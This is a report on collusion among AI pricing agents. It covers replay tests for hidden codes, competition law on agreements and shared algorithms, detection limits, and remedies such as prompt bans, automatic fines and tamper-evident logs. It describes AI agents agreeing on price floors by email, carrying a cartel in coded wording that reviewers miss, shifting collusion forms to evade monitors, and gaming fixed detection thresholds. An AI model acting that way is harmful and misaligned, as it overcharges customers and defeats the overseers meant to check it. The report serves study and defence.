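| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and a code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with stated intention that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

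The test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one, but reading the messages did not. When Claude Haiku read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it answered "no" for all 50 markets.

The nine flagged markets in the first row may not all be false alarms. Denamganaï explains that the other sellers, whose messages were unscripted, openly discussed price floors. Competitors that do this may well be colluding explicitly, even if no one told them to. Claude Haiku might have flagged a real problem while missing the one planted in the experiment.

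The evidence for the replay test comes from one model and one kind of market. The experimenter supplied the code, and rewording always or nearly always destroyed it. The test can't detect a code carried by a message's meaning rather than its wording, because rewording preserves the meaning. It would also have trouble with a convention learned from common training, because the outsider might know it too. As expected, the test didn't detect a shared bonus without hidden messages.

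Replaying an agent requires its instructions, its notes and the model it runs on. An overseer investigating two rival firms would need these from the firm that received the suspicious messages. An overseer without them can still compare the wording of past messages with the prices that followed, but it can't check whether a different wording would have led to a different price.

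## What the law counts as an agreement

In the test market, customers pay 1.925 whether the sellers' agents agreed on that price in a chat, hid the agreement in a note about deliveries, or arrived at it by watching each other. Competition law treats the first two cases as a cartel, but the same price is usually lawful if the agents only watched each other.

The main prohibitions apply to agreements, not to high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. A firm that sets a high price on its own has not conspired with anyone. If the law banned high prices, courts would have to work out the competitive price in every market, and firms could not easily tell in advance whether their prices were legal.

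### Agreement and plus factors in US law

US courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. It needn't be written down, and plaintiffs can prove it with circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone don't prove an agreement, because each firm may have responded to the market independently. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent action.

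The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), an appeals court decision about hotel prices in Atlantic City, lists three kinds:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct against the firm's own interest, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between rivals or a plan they all adopted.

Motive and self-interest are weak evidence of an agreement when a market has few sellers. Every seller would like higher prices, and each may avoid undercutting because the others would quickly match the cut. A regret audit would flag a seller that avoids undercutting for this reason, but a court could still conclude that it acted alone. The decisive evidence therefore tends to be messages, exchanged data or a sudden change in business practice, and agents that only watch prices produce little such evidence.

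### Concerted practices in the EU and the UK

EU law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. In its 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms have not reached an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A single disclosure can be enough, because if a firm tells a rival its future prices and the rival stays in the market, the Court presumes that the rival takes the information into account.

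Suppose an agent emails a competitor that it will charge 1.90 next week. The competitor's agent doesn't reply, but then charges 1.90 that week. A US court would ask whether the email and the matching price show a shared commitment. An EU authority could start from the presumption, which the firm that received the email would have to rebut.

EU law still requires some contact between firms, direct or indirect. The Court has said that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do, and in *Wood Pulp* (1993) it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, which saw only each other's prices, would probably fall outside the prohibition.

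The UK's Chapter I prohibition also covers agreements and concerted practices. But the CMA says in its March 2026 post that it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. A market investigation looks for problems in a market rather than breaches of the law by particular firms, and it leads to orders instead of fines.

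In 2014, the CMA's predecessor found coordination among British cement producers. Its remedies included a forced plant sale and limits on letters announcing price increases. The CMA could in principle impose conditions on pricing agents in the same way, although it announced no plan to do so in its post. The European Commission consulted on a similar power in 2020 but did not pursue it.

### A deal that neither owner knew about

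Several models in the vending simulations agreed on a price floor by email. If the agents of two rival firms did this and no employee of either firm read the messages, it would be unclear whether the firms themselves had made an agreement. The same emails would prove an agreement if two managers had exchanged them.

The case for holding firms liable for their AI agents' collusion starts from how the law treats employees. In 1972, a US appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction for a purchasing agent's part in a boycott of suppliers, even though the company had told him not to take part. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compared a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control, and concluded that a firm can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm determined its prices.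 Prompers, Ford and Plötz reach the same conclusion about AI agents in *Agentic AI*, and expect regulators to ask whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. Another argument for liability is that the deployer chose the agent's goal, gave it an email account and kept the profits.

In the defence's favour, an agreement requires a meeting of minds, and a language model is not a legal person. US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of their users, so the rules about disobedient employees don't automatically apply. An instrument has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. Two EU rulings from 2016 also help the defence. In *Eturas*, a case about travel agencies on a shared booking system, the Court held that sending the agencies a message about a cap on discounts did not by itself prove that they knew about the cap. A firm could similarly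 argue that it didn't know the contents of an email that only its AI agent had opened. In *VM Remonts*, the Court held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's collusion only if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

The clearest US statement on intent comes from *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, who then led criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". He raised the possibility that a conspirator could deploy an agent to coordinate with other conspirators' agents. That person already intends to collude, so the agent makes little difference. If neither owner knows that the agents are colluding, nobody fits his description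 of someone who knowingly uses a system to do what would be unlawful directly.

Criminal charges against individuals would therefore be difficult. Prosecutors have to show that someone intended the conduct, though not that the defendant knew it was a crime. Glad cites a 2023 article in which Asil and Wollmann consider criminal liability probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager, a case in which at least one person understands the deal.

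Civil liability for the firms seems more likely, and ignorance becomes a weaker defence as evidence about the models accumulates. After Andon Labs' simulations, a firm that gives a model like Fable 5 a profit target and the email addresses of the firm's rivals will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a cartel. If an employee later reads the messages and leaves the agent running, the firm can no longer claim ignorance.

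### A deal that nobody could have read

The law treats a coded agreement like any other agreement. In 1998, the US Justice Department sued three bidders in a federal auction of radio spectrum, alleging that they had used the last digits of their bids to identify the licences they wanted their rivals to leave alone. The bidders settled.

Communicating in code suggests that people knew they were doing something wrong, but it may help a firm's defence when its AI agents do it. The firm's employees might have read every message, seen only remarks about delivery dates, and had no reason to intervene.

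If that defence always succeeded, a firm would be legally safer with an agent it could not understand than with one that wrote plainly, even though its customers would be overcharged just as much. The firm could also have reduced the risk without deciphering the messages, for example by not letting its agent send free text to competitors. But a penalty can't deter something a careful firm couldn't foresee, and there is much less evidence that rival firms' agents hide messages without instruction than that they form cartels in plain language. A court could therefore make the firm repay the overcharge but fine it only if it had ignored a known risk.

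Proof may matter more than either argument. If an authority can't show that a code existed, its only evidence is parallel prices and small talk. It would then have to treat the case as tacit collusion, so in practice a well-hidden agreement could be protected as if there were no agreement.

### Rivals that share a pricing supplier

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that sells pricing software to all of them. US lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. If the customers have such an agreement, the arrangement can be price-fixing, which is illegal per se, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that it harmed competition. Otherwise, there are only separate contracts between the supplier and each customer, and courts weigh their benefits against their harms.

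The best-known supplier is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 for using landlords' confidential data to align rents, and the two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. Glad describes the main terms:

- RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old.
- It may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state.
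- It must accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against the landlords.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the settlement sets separate limits on running the software and on training it. RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when the software generates a price, and must stop using data from active leases to train its models. Despite the headline, MLex's summary describes the approval as preliminary, and a July 2026 filing in the same case still set out what would happen after the court entered the judgment.

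RealPage pays no damages under the settlement, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial and that the settlement is not an admission. The settlement therefore shows what the government objects to, but not whether the software was illegal.

Courts have disagreed about another supplier, Cendyn, whose software recommends prices to casino hotels. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a case about hotels in Atlantic City, becoming the first federal appeals court to let such a claim past a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

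The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, knew that its rivals did the same, and accepted the recommended price 90% of the time. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. Empty rooms are especially costly to casino hotels, which also lose gambling revenue. The Third Circuit wrote that it could think of no explanation for the high prices other than collusion. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which is a partial explanation. But at this stage of the case, the court had to accept the allegations as true and decide only whether collusion was plausible.

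The hotels replied that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could always override its prices. The court didn't accept either point as a reason to dismiss the case. Collusion could have begun after the last hotel joined, and an agreement on prices is still price-fixing if firms sometimes deviate from it. The lower court had also faulted the guests for not explaining how the software pooled the data. The Third Circuit considered this unfair because the guests could hardly know how proprietary software worked before Cendyn had to disclose any evidence.

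Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus emerging among courts that claims can go ahead if competitors allegedly gave the supplier sensitive non-public data that it pooled to recommend prices, but not without such pooling. On that test, a vendor whose LLM agents serve rival sellers and share a memory of each seller's confidential sales would be in roughly the same position as Cendyn.

### Rivals that use the same general-purpose model

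A rim is harder to find when two firms separately subscribe to the same language model. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit agreed that courts should not condemn an industry just for using the same software, and distinguished independent use from pooled data. In comments to the US authorities in 2026, ICLE also asked them to require evidence of coordination, not just parallel use of a tool. A shared model may lead two agents to set similar prices, but that similarity does not amount to an agreement.

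Glad suggests one way a general-purpose model could become a hub. He says most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default. If the inputs include confidential prices, and competing firms using the model know this, each could be contributing to the advice the other receives.

This theory depends heavily on the facts. Business contracts often exclude customers' data from training, and a model trained months ago is unlikely to reflect a rival's current price. Knowing that a provider trains on inputs falls short of agreeing with a competitor to follow the resulting model's recommendations. The risk is greater if the firms discuss their choice of model beforehand, or if someone builds a pricing service on the model that collects their data.

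The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, a landlord in the RealPage case, goes further than the court decisions. It would bar Willow Bridge from using outside pricing software trained on other owners' non-public data, and from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. The definition of pricing software covers anything that generates or recommends rents. It exempts general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel but not language models, so a chatbot that suggests a rent might be covered. The judgment would bind only Willow Bridge, but other landlords can see from it what the government considers risky.

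### Should some pricing algorithms be illegal?

Harrington's proposal would close the gap for tacit collusion by prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, whether or not anyone communicated. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Reward-punishment schemes are what keep prices high. Communication only helps firms set them up.
- The law focuses on communication because courts can't observe the strategies in managers' heads.
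- Pricing agents can learn such schemes without communicating or reaching a mutual understanding, so the existing law doesn't cover them.
- Authorities can examine a pricing algorithm by reading its code or recording how it responds to different price histories.
- The law should therefore prohibit algorithms with the properties that sustain supracompetitive prices.

He would identify those properties by experiment. Researchers would let learning algorithms compete in simulated markets and compare those that reached high prices with those that priced competitively. They would then bar the algorithms from using the features found only in the high-price group and check whether prices fell.

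The claim about existing law is largely accurate for the US and the EU, but less so for the UK because of its market investigations. The emphasis on reward and punishment is more doubtful. Gemini and Claude agents kept prices high while rarely responding to undercutting, so a ban on punishment would not have covered most of what they did. LLM agents are also harder to examine, because they have no readable pricing rule and may behave differently when tested.

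The oldest objection is that a firm can't ignore its rivals' prices. Donald Turner, an antitrust scholar, argued in 1962 that courts could not sensibly order it to, since any rational seller in a small market considers how the others will react. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made a similar point in 1988 when he explained why the law allows firms to take rivals' reactions into account when setting prices. An agent that maximises only its next-round profit will often answer a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. A law against responding to rivals' prices would forbid that cut, and customers would pay more.

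Harrington's proposal is narrower than the order Turner considered. A rule could allow a price cut that raises profit immediately but prohibit an agent from staying at the competitive price for several rounds after its rival has returned to a high one. A firm can also test software for this behaviour before using it, whereas it can't remove a strategy from a manager's head. The objection therefore defeats a general ban on responding to rivals, but not a ban on a well-defined kind of punishment.

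It is still hard to tell whether an agent cut its price to punish a rival, out of ordinary self-interest, or by mistake. Because the rule would penalise some low prices, a cautious firm might program its agent to respond less to any price cut, which could weaken competition. It seems too early for a general ban on this basis, at least for LLM agents. Requiring firms to test their agents and keep the records would be easier to justify.

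### The position in October 2026

US policy on shared algorithms has changed little across two administrations. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) describes court filings from 2023 and 2025 in which the Justice Department argued that competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm can be illegal per se. In the Atlantic City case, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added that price-fixing doesn't require direct communication and can involve recommendations that nobody has to follow. The two agencies have also asked the public whether new guidance on collaboration between competitors should cover algorithmic pricing.

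No US court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman. A 2015 criminal case ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case. Glad warned in his speech that such charges remain possible, but said he was "not previewing a charging theory".

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy in any industry. Troutman Pepper Locke quotes the definition, which includes any technology that two or more people use and that uses competitor data to recommend a price. The quoted wording doesn't require the data to be confidential, so two agents that run on the same model and read each other's public prices could fit it.

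They would not necessarily break the law, because AB 325 still requires a conspiracy or coercion. A commentary on Mondaq therefore expresses doubt that the act prohibits much that wasn't already illegal. The act's rule on complaints may matter more. According to the California Legislature's analysis, plaintiffs need to show only that a conspiracy is plausible and don't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes a case easier to start, but plaintiffs must still prove the conspiracy to win. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the rule.

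New York's 2025 law applies to residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*). It targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. It covers landlords who know what the software does and those who act with reckless disregard. A similar standard for pricing agents would cover deployers that ignored an obvious risk of collusion, but not those that had no reason to suspect it.

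The Commission's 2023 guidelines cover pricing algorithms in general, not LLM agents. LexBlog reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had already said that firms must "ensure antitrust compliance by design" even if they don't always know how an automated system will decide. The CMA gives more specific advice, suggesting that firms stress-test the wording of their prompts and consider telling pricing models explicitly not to collude. It now also offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and up to £250,000 to informants.

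No authority appears to have brought a case over agents that colluded on their own initiative, although one could be investigating in private. In the CMA's 2016 case against two online poster sellers, people made the agreement and used software to carry it out. The RealPage and Cendyn cases concern businesses that chose to give a supplier their data. The CMA and Glad treat collusion between autonomous agents as a possibility to prepare for.

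## What each party can see, and how the three forms compare

A single inbox can contain all the evidence of an explicit agreement, but the evidence of tacit or steganographic collusion is usually spread across several organisations. The table shows what each party can normally see of one firm's pricing agent.

| Party | Messages | Prices | Costs | Chain of thought | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
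| Deployer | All | All | Yes | If the provider reveals it | Only if it runs the model itself |
| Rival firm | Those exchanged with its own agent | Published ones | No | No | No |
| Marketplace | Those sent through its platform | Those on its platform | No | No | No |
| Model provider | Those the model reads or writes | Those the model reads or writes | Only if the agent's input includes them | Yes, while it keeps records | Yes |
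| Competition authority | By legal order | Published ones | By legal order | By legal order, if anyone kept it | By legal order, if the model still exists |

The provider's row applies only when the model runs on the provider's computers. If a firm downloads an open model and runs it itself, the provider sees nothing.

### Which evidence has to be pooled

Any party that holds the messages, including a rival whose agent turned the offer down, can notice explicit collusion without help from other parties. A marketplace would miss an agreement that the agents made by email.

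Tacit collusion is harder for any one party to detect alone. A marketplace sees every seller's prices but not their costs, so it can't tell whether a high price reflects a high margin or a product that is expensive to supply. A deployer knows its own costs and may be able to read its agent's reasoning, but it doesn't know how the rival's agent would respond to a price cut. Even the complete reasoning of both agents might not show whether they are colluding, since Lee and Park found that an agent can describe its pricing accurately and still charge supracompetitive prices.

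With steganographic collusion, a marketplace that carries the sellers' messages and lists their prices could notice that one seller's wording predicts its rival's next price. But it lacks the private records needed to confirm this with Denamganaï's replay test. Only a provider that serves both firms and keeps their records might have all of this information.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) gives some idea of how much it helps to have wider access. Its monitor reads the internal states of language models that bid in a simulated auction. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 when all bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. The paper also tested ways of undoing the collusion, which restored the bid distribution better by 58.3 percentage points with access to the internals of three quarters of the bidders than with access to one quarter. The AUROC figures combine collusion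 in text with collusion through a fixed code, so they don't show how well the monitor detects each kind separately.

Ghanem suggests that cooperating organisations could give an auditor limited access to their models' internals. The auditor should be independent of the sellers, because rivals that showed each other their costs and pricing instructions would be sharing the information a cartel needs.

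### Who gains from not looking

In the test market, a deployer earns 51% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. A deployer that reads its agent's messages could also lose the defence of ignorance. Deployers therefore have a financial and a legal reason not to read them, unless the law treats a failure to check as a fault in itself.

A rival that refuses to join a cartel might not report it either, because it can undercut the cartel's members and earn more than it would under ordinary competition.

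A marketplace's incentive to look for collusion depends on how it charges sellers. With a percentage commission, it would earn about 1% more if both sellers in the test market charged the monopoly price, because the higher price slightly outweighs the lost sales. With a fixed fee per sale, it would earn 23% less. Model providers often promise business customers confidentiality, and reporting one customer could drive others away. A competition authority has the best reason to look, but it usually needs some evidence before it can demand private records.

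### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 in 200 pairs of agents colludes, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs. Among 10,000 pairs, 50 collude and 9,950 don't. The test flags 45 of the colluding pairs and about 498 of the honest ones, so 45 of 543 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. An investigator would have to check about 12 alarms for each case found, and would miss five colluding pairs even after checking every alarm.

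Nobody knows what share of real pairs collude, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. If 1 in 20 pairs colluded, about 49% of the same test's alarms would be correct. In the original example, adding a second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 62%. But two tests that use the same prices aren't independent, because an unusual but honest pricing pattern could set off both.

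The cost of checking 12 alarms differs greatly between the forms:

- **Explicit:** If the investigator already has the messages, reading 12 conversations might take an afternoon.
- **Tacit:** The investigator has to estimate costs and demand or rerun the agents, which could take months for each alarm. A confirmed case may also turn out to be lawful.
- **Steganographic:** Replaying an agent may be cheap, but getting its records from a firm that profits from the agreement probably isn't. A negative result doesn't clear the firm, because a code based on a message's meaning would survive rewording.

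A 5% false-alarm rate might be acceptable for a tool that scans messages but far too high for a price screen that triggers full investigations.

### Does policing one form push agents into another?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes explicit collusion as the easiest form to detect by monitoring communication. It warns developers not to optimise agents against the signal from this monitoring, because that would encourage tacit and steganographic collusion instead.

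The claim assumes that something still rewards high prices once the agents stop sending plain messages. This could be the training process, the agent's own reasoning about its profit target, or a deployer that keeps whichever agent earns the most without getting caught. The claim also assumes that the agents can collude without plain messages. Tacit collusion requires them to find a common price without communicating. Steganographic collusion requires both to understand the same code, and an agent that switches to it alone gains nothing.

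Some evidence suggests that agents shift from explicit to tacit collusion. When Anthropic removed the private channel from its simulated market, the agents matched each other's prices on a public board, although competition can also produce matching prices. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, the average trade price under oversight fell to about its level without messages, so if the sellers switched to other methods, those methods worked less well.

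The best evidence for a shift to hidden messages comes from Mathew and colleagues' training experiments, in which hidden communication emerged under badly designed rewards. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared agents that could communicate openly with agents that could send only numbers, agents whose numbers were random, and agents that could send nothing. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-4o agents in these repeated games could develop the kind of simple signals that steganographic collusion would need. This is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that agents in a market would switch to such signals to escape an overseer.

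In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two agents playing a bluffing card game adopted a secret channel that the researchers had supplied. In the 31 games analysed, they sent 1,869 messages, 74% of which contained an explicit pact not to challenge each other. The agents were willing to collude, but they had no reason to use a code, because their opponents couldn't read the channel and no overseer had blocked an earlier attempt to collude.

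Agents that can coordinate by price alone seem likely to shift from explicit to tacit collusion, since tacit collusion requires no secret code and is usually lawful. There is much less reason to expect separately deployed agents to start hiding messages. A direct test would be to run the same agents with and without a message monitor, then reword their messages to see whether any price increase that remains under monitoring depends on the wording.

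Policing messages could help customers even if the agents switched to colluding silently. For example, if agents that talk reach a price of 1.90 and silent ones only 1.65, customers save 0.25 per unit. The warning about training is still sensible, because an overseer can use a monitor to find collusion without also rewarding agents for evading it. But a firm that discards every agent the monitor flags and keeps the most profitable of the others creates much the same pressure to evade the monitor, even if it never trains a model.

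### Telling agents not to collude

Some measures are meant to keep prices down without requiring proof of collusion. The easiest is to add a sentence to the agents' instructions. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents in the test market to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and ran each combination five times.

| Two sellers | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
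| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The instruction eliminated the high prices, but in three of the four combinations it left prices far below the competitive level of 1.473. Patient agents with the instruction charged about the same as myopic agents without it. The patient agents may have stopped considering later rounds, or treated any sizeable profit margin as suspicious.

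At a price of 1.04, each firm earns only about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would choose this instruction. Keppo and colleagues also point out that firms may lack an incentive to add it and authorities may be unable to verify it. A better instruction might tell the agent to assume its rival won't react and to maximise its own profit, which describes competitive pricing more precisely.

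A written ban worked much less well in another market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms choose how much of two products to make. Their ban prohibited coordinating output, dividing products and restricting production to raise prices. They paired each of three models with itself and with the others, in 90 runs with the ban and 90 without. Severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without the ban and 44% with it.

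With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the ban seemed to make collusion worse. Its average severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4, but with only 15 runs in each condition, this could be chance. The two experiments used different markets, wording and measures, so it's unclear why their results differ so much. Both tested only tacit collusion, although an instruction could in principle discourage all three forms.

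### Public rules with automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested what they call a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the rules for moving between them. A firm starts as active, can move to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and can return to good standing if its conduct improves. A program with fixed thresholds checks the public production figures for concentration, specialisation, synchronised changes and unusually rigid output. A second program applies the penalties, and the agents read their status each round.

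The fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. To deter collusion, they should satisfy

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where p is the probability that the system detects and penalises the collusion, S is the expected penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round. In Lin and colleagues' main setting, dividing the products raises each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800, so Δπ is 356. A single 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which would be enough if p were at least 0.57. A 100% fine would be enough if p were at least 0.20. The formula counts only one round of extra profit, so if firms can collude for five rounds before the system reacts, the penalty has to be about five times as large.

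With the graph, severe market division fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Average severity fell from 3.10 to 1.82, with a drop for all six combinations of models. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty or warning. It therefore kept correcting the agents during the game instead of deterring them from the start.

The result probably overstates the benefit to customers, because the severity score measures specialisation and concentration, the same two things the program penalised. Agents could have improved their scores by spreading production across both products without producing more in total. The notices also told them to diversify, so it is hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that was due to the fines.

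The graph addresses tacit market division. It might also catch explicit or steganographic agreements that lead to the same production pattern, but the experiment didn't test this because the firms couldn't send messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave communication between firms for future work. They also warn that agents could learn to stay just below the fixed thresholds.

### Damages and an unpredictable competitor

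*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three measures against tacit collusion. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the test market, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues, with seven runs per condition.

| Measure | Price, profit prompt | Price, sales prompt | Competitive price | Profit-prompt runs above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
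| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The damages rule deducts an expected penalty from each firm's profit every round. The penalty grows with the firm's past overcharges and with the probability of detection, which rises with the market price. Garra based it on a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but fixed fines don't. Nobody told the agents about the rule, so they could learn about it only through lower profits.

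An authority would need to know the competitive and monopoly prices to apply this formula, and it usually knows neither. In practice, companies also tend to pay damages years later, so an agent that reads only recent profits wouldn't connect the damages with its prices. The damages would affect the agent only if its deployer changed the instructions or the profit target in response.

The third seller, which chose random prices around 1.47, had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two sellers and lowered the competitive price to 1.38. Its effect therefore combines disrupted coordination with ordinary added competition. In a real market, someone would have to supply the products and bear any losses, and a marketplace that did this would be competing with its own sellers. Garra calls the estimates exploratory, and the ranking of the warning and the damages rule could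 change because there were only seven runs of one model.

### Rules a marketplace could set

Marketplaces can also make undercutting more profitable. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that a platform can destabilise collusion by steering demand towards cheaper sellers, according to Keppo and colleagues, who describe the work as aimed at Q-learning. It therefore provides little evidence about LLM agents.

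If the marketplace in the test market showed each customer only the cheapest product, a seller that slightly undercut its partner would double its profit. In the ordinary test market, the best price cut raises profit by 22%. But a price war would also be a more severe threat, because competition would push profits close to zero. Under a grim trigger, the discount factor needed for collusion would therefore rise only from 0.39 to 0.50, and patient agents could still collude. Customers would also lose the choice between two different products.

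Steering could work against all three forms, because it rewards breaking an agreement however the agents reached it. Hiding sellers' prices from each other is aimed mainly at tacit collusion. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, prices fell even when only one of two sellers could not see the other's prices. But a rival's agent could visit the marketplace as a customer and read the prices there.

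### Certificates and records

A regulator could require pricing agents to pass a test before firms use them. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors have to check more than the model and the prompt. In their market, agents that named a single price kept prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that assigned probabilities to possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The agents' opponents also affected the result.

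A certificate would therefore have to cover the model version, the instructions, the history the agent sees and the format of its answers. It would require testing the agent against several kinds of rivals, and retesting it after any important change. Passing would be evidence about tacit collusion under those conditions. A test for explicit collusion would have to include messages from rivals that propose an agreement.

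Certifying that an agent never hides messages is much harder, because a test that finds none can't rule out a hidden channel that sends information so slowly that it barely changes the text.

Firms could also keep records of the messages, the prices, the costs they entered, the agent's instructions and notes, and the exact model version, so that an investigator could reconstruct what happened. These records would help with all three forms of collusion, although they wouldn't lower prices by themselves. Ghanem recommends audit logs that preserve the information a detector needs, since a short summary could leave out the wording or timing that carried a signal.

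The governance graph has a log whose entries can't be changed or deleted. Each entry identifies the version of the rules in force by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the rules' text that changes if the text does. The log records evidence from the public market and the resulting penalties, so it wouldn't reveal a private agreement.

Firms could use the same technique for their own records, depositing the fingerprint of each day's log with an authority and keeping the log itself confidential. If an investigation began later, the authority could check that the firm hadn't changed the log. It couldn't tell whether the firm had entered a false cost or left out a conversation, so it would still need to compare the log with the records of the rival, the marketplace and the provider.
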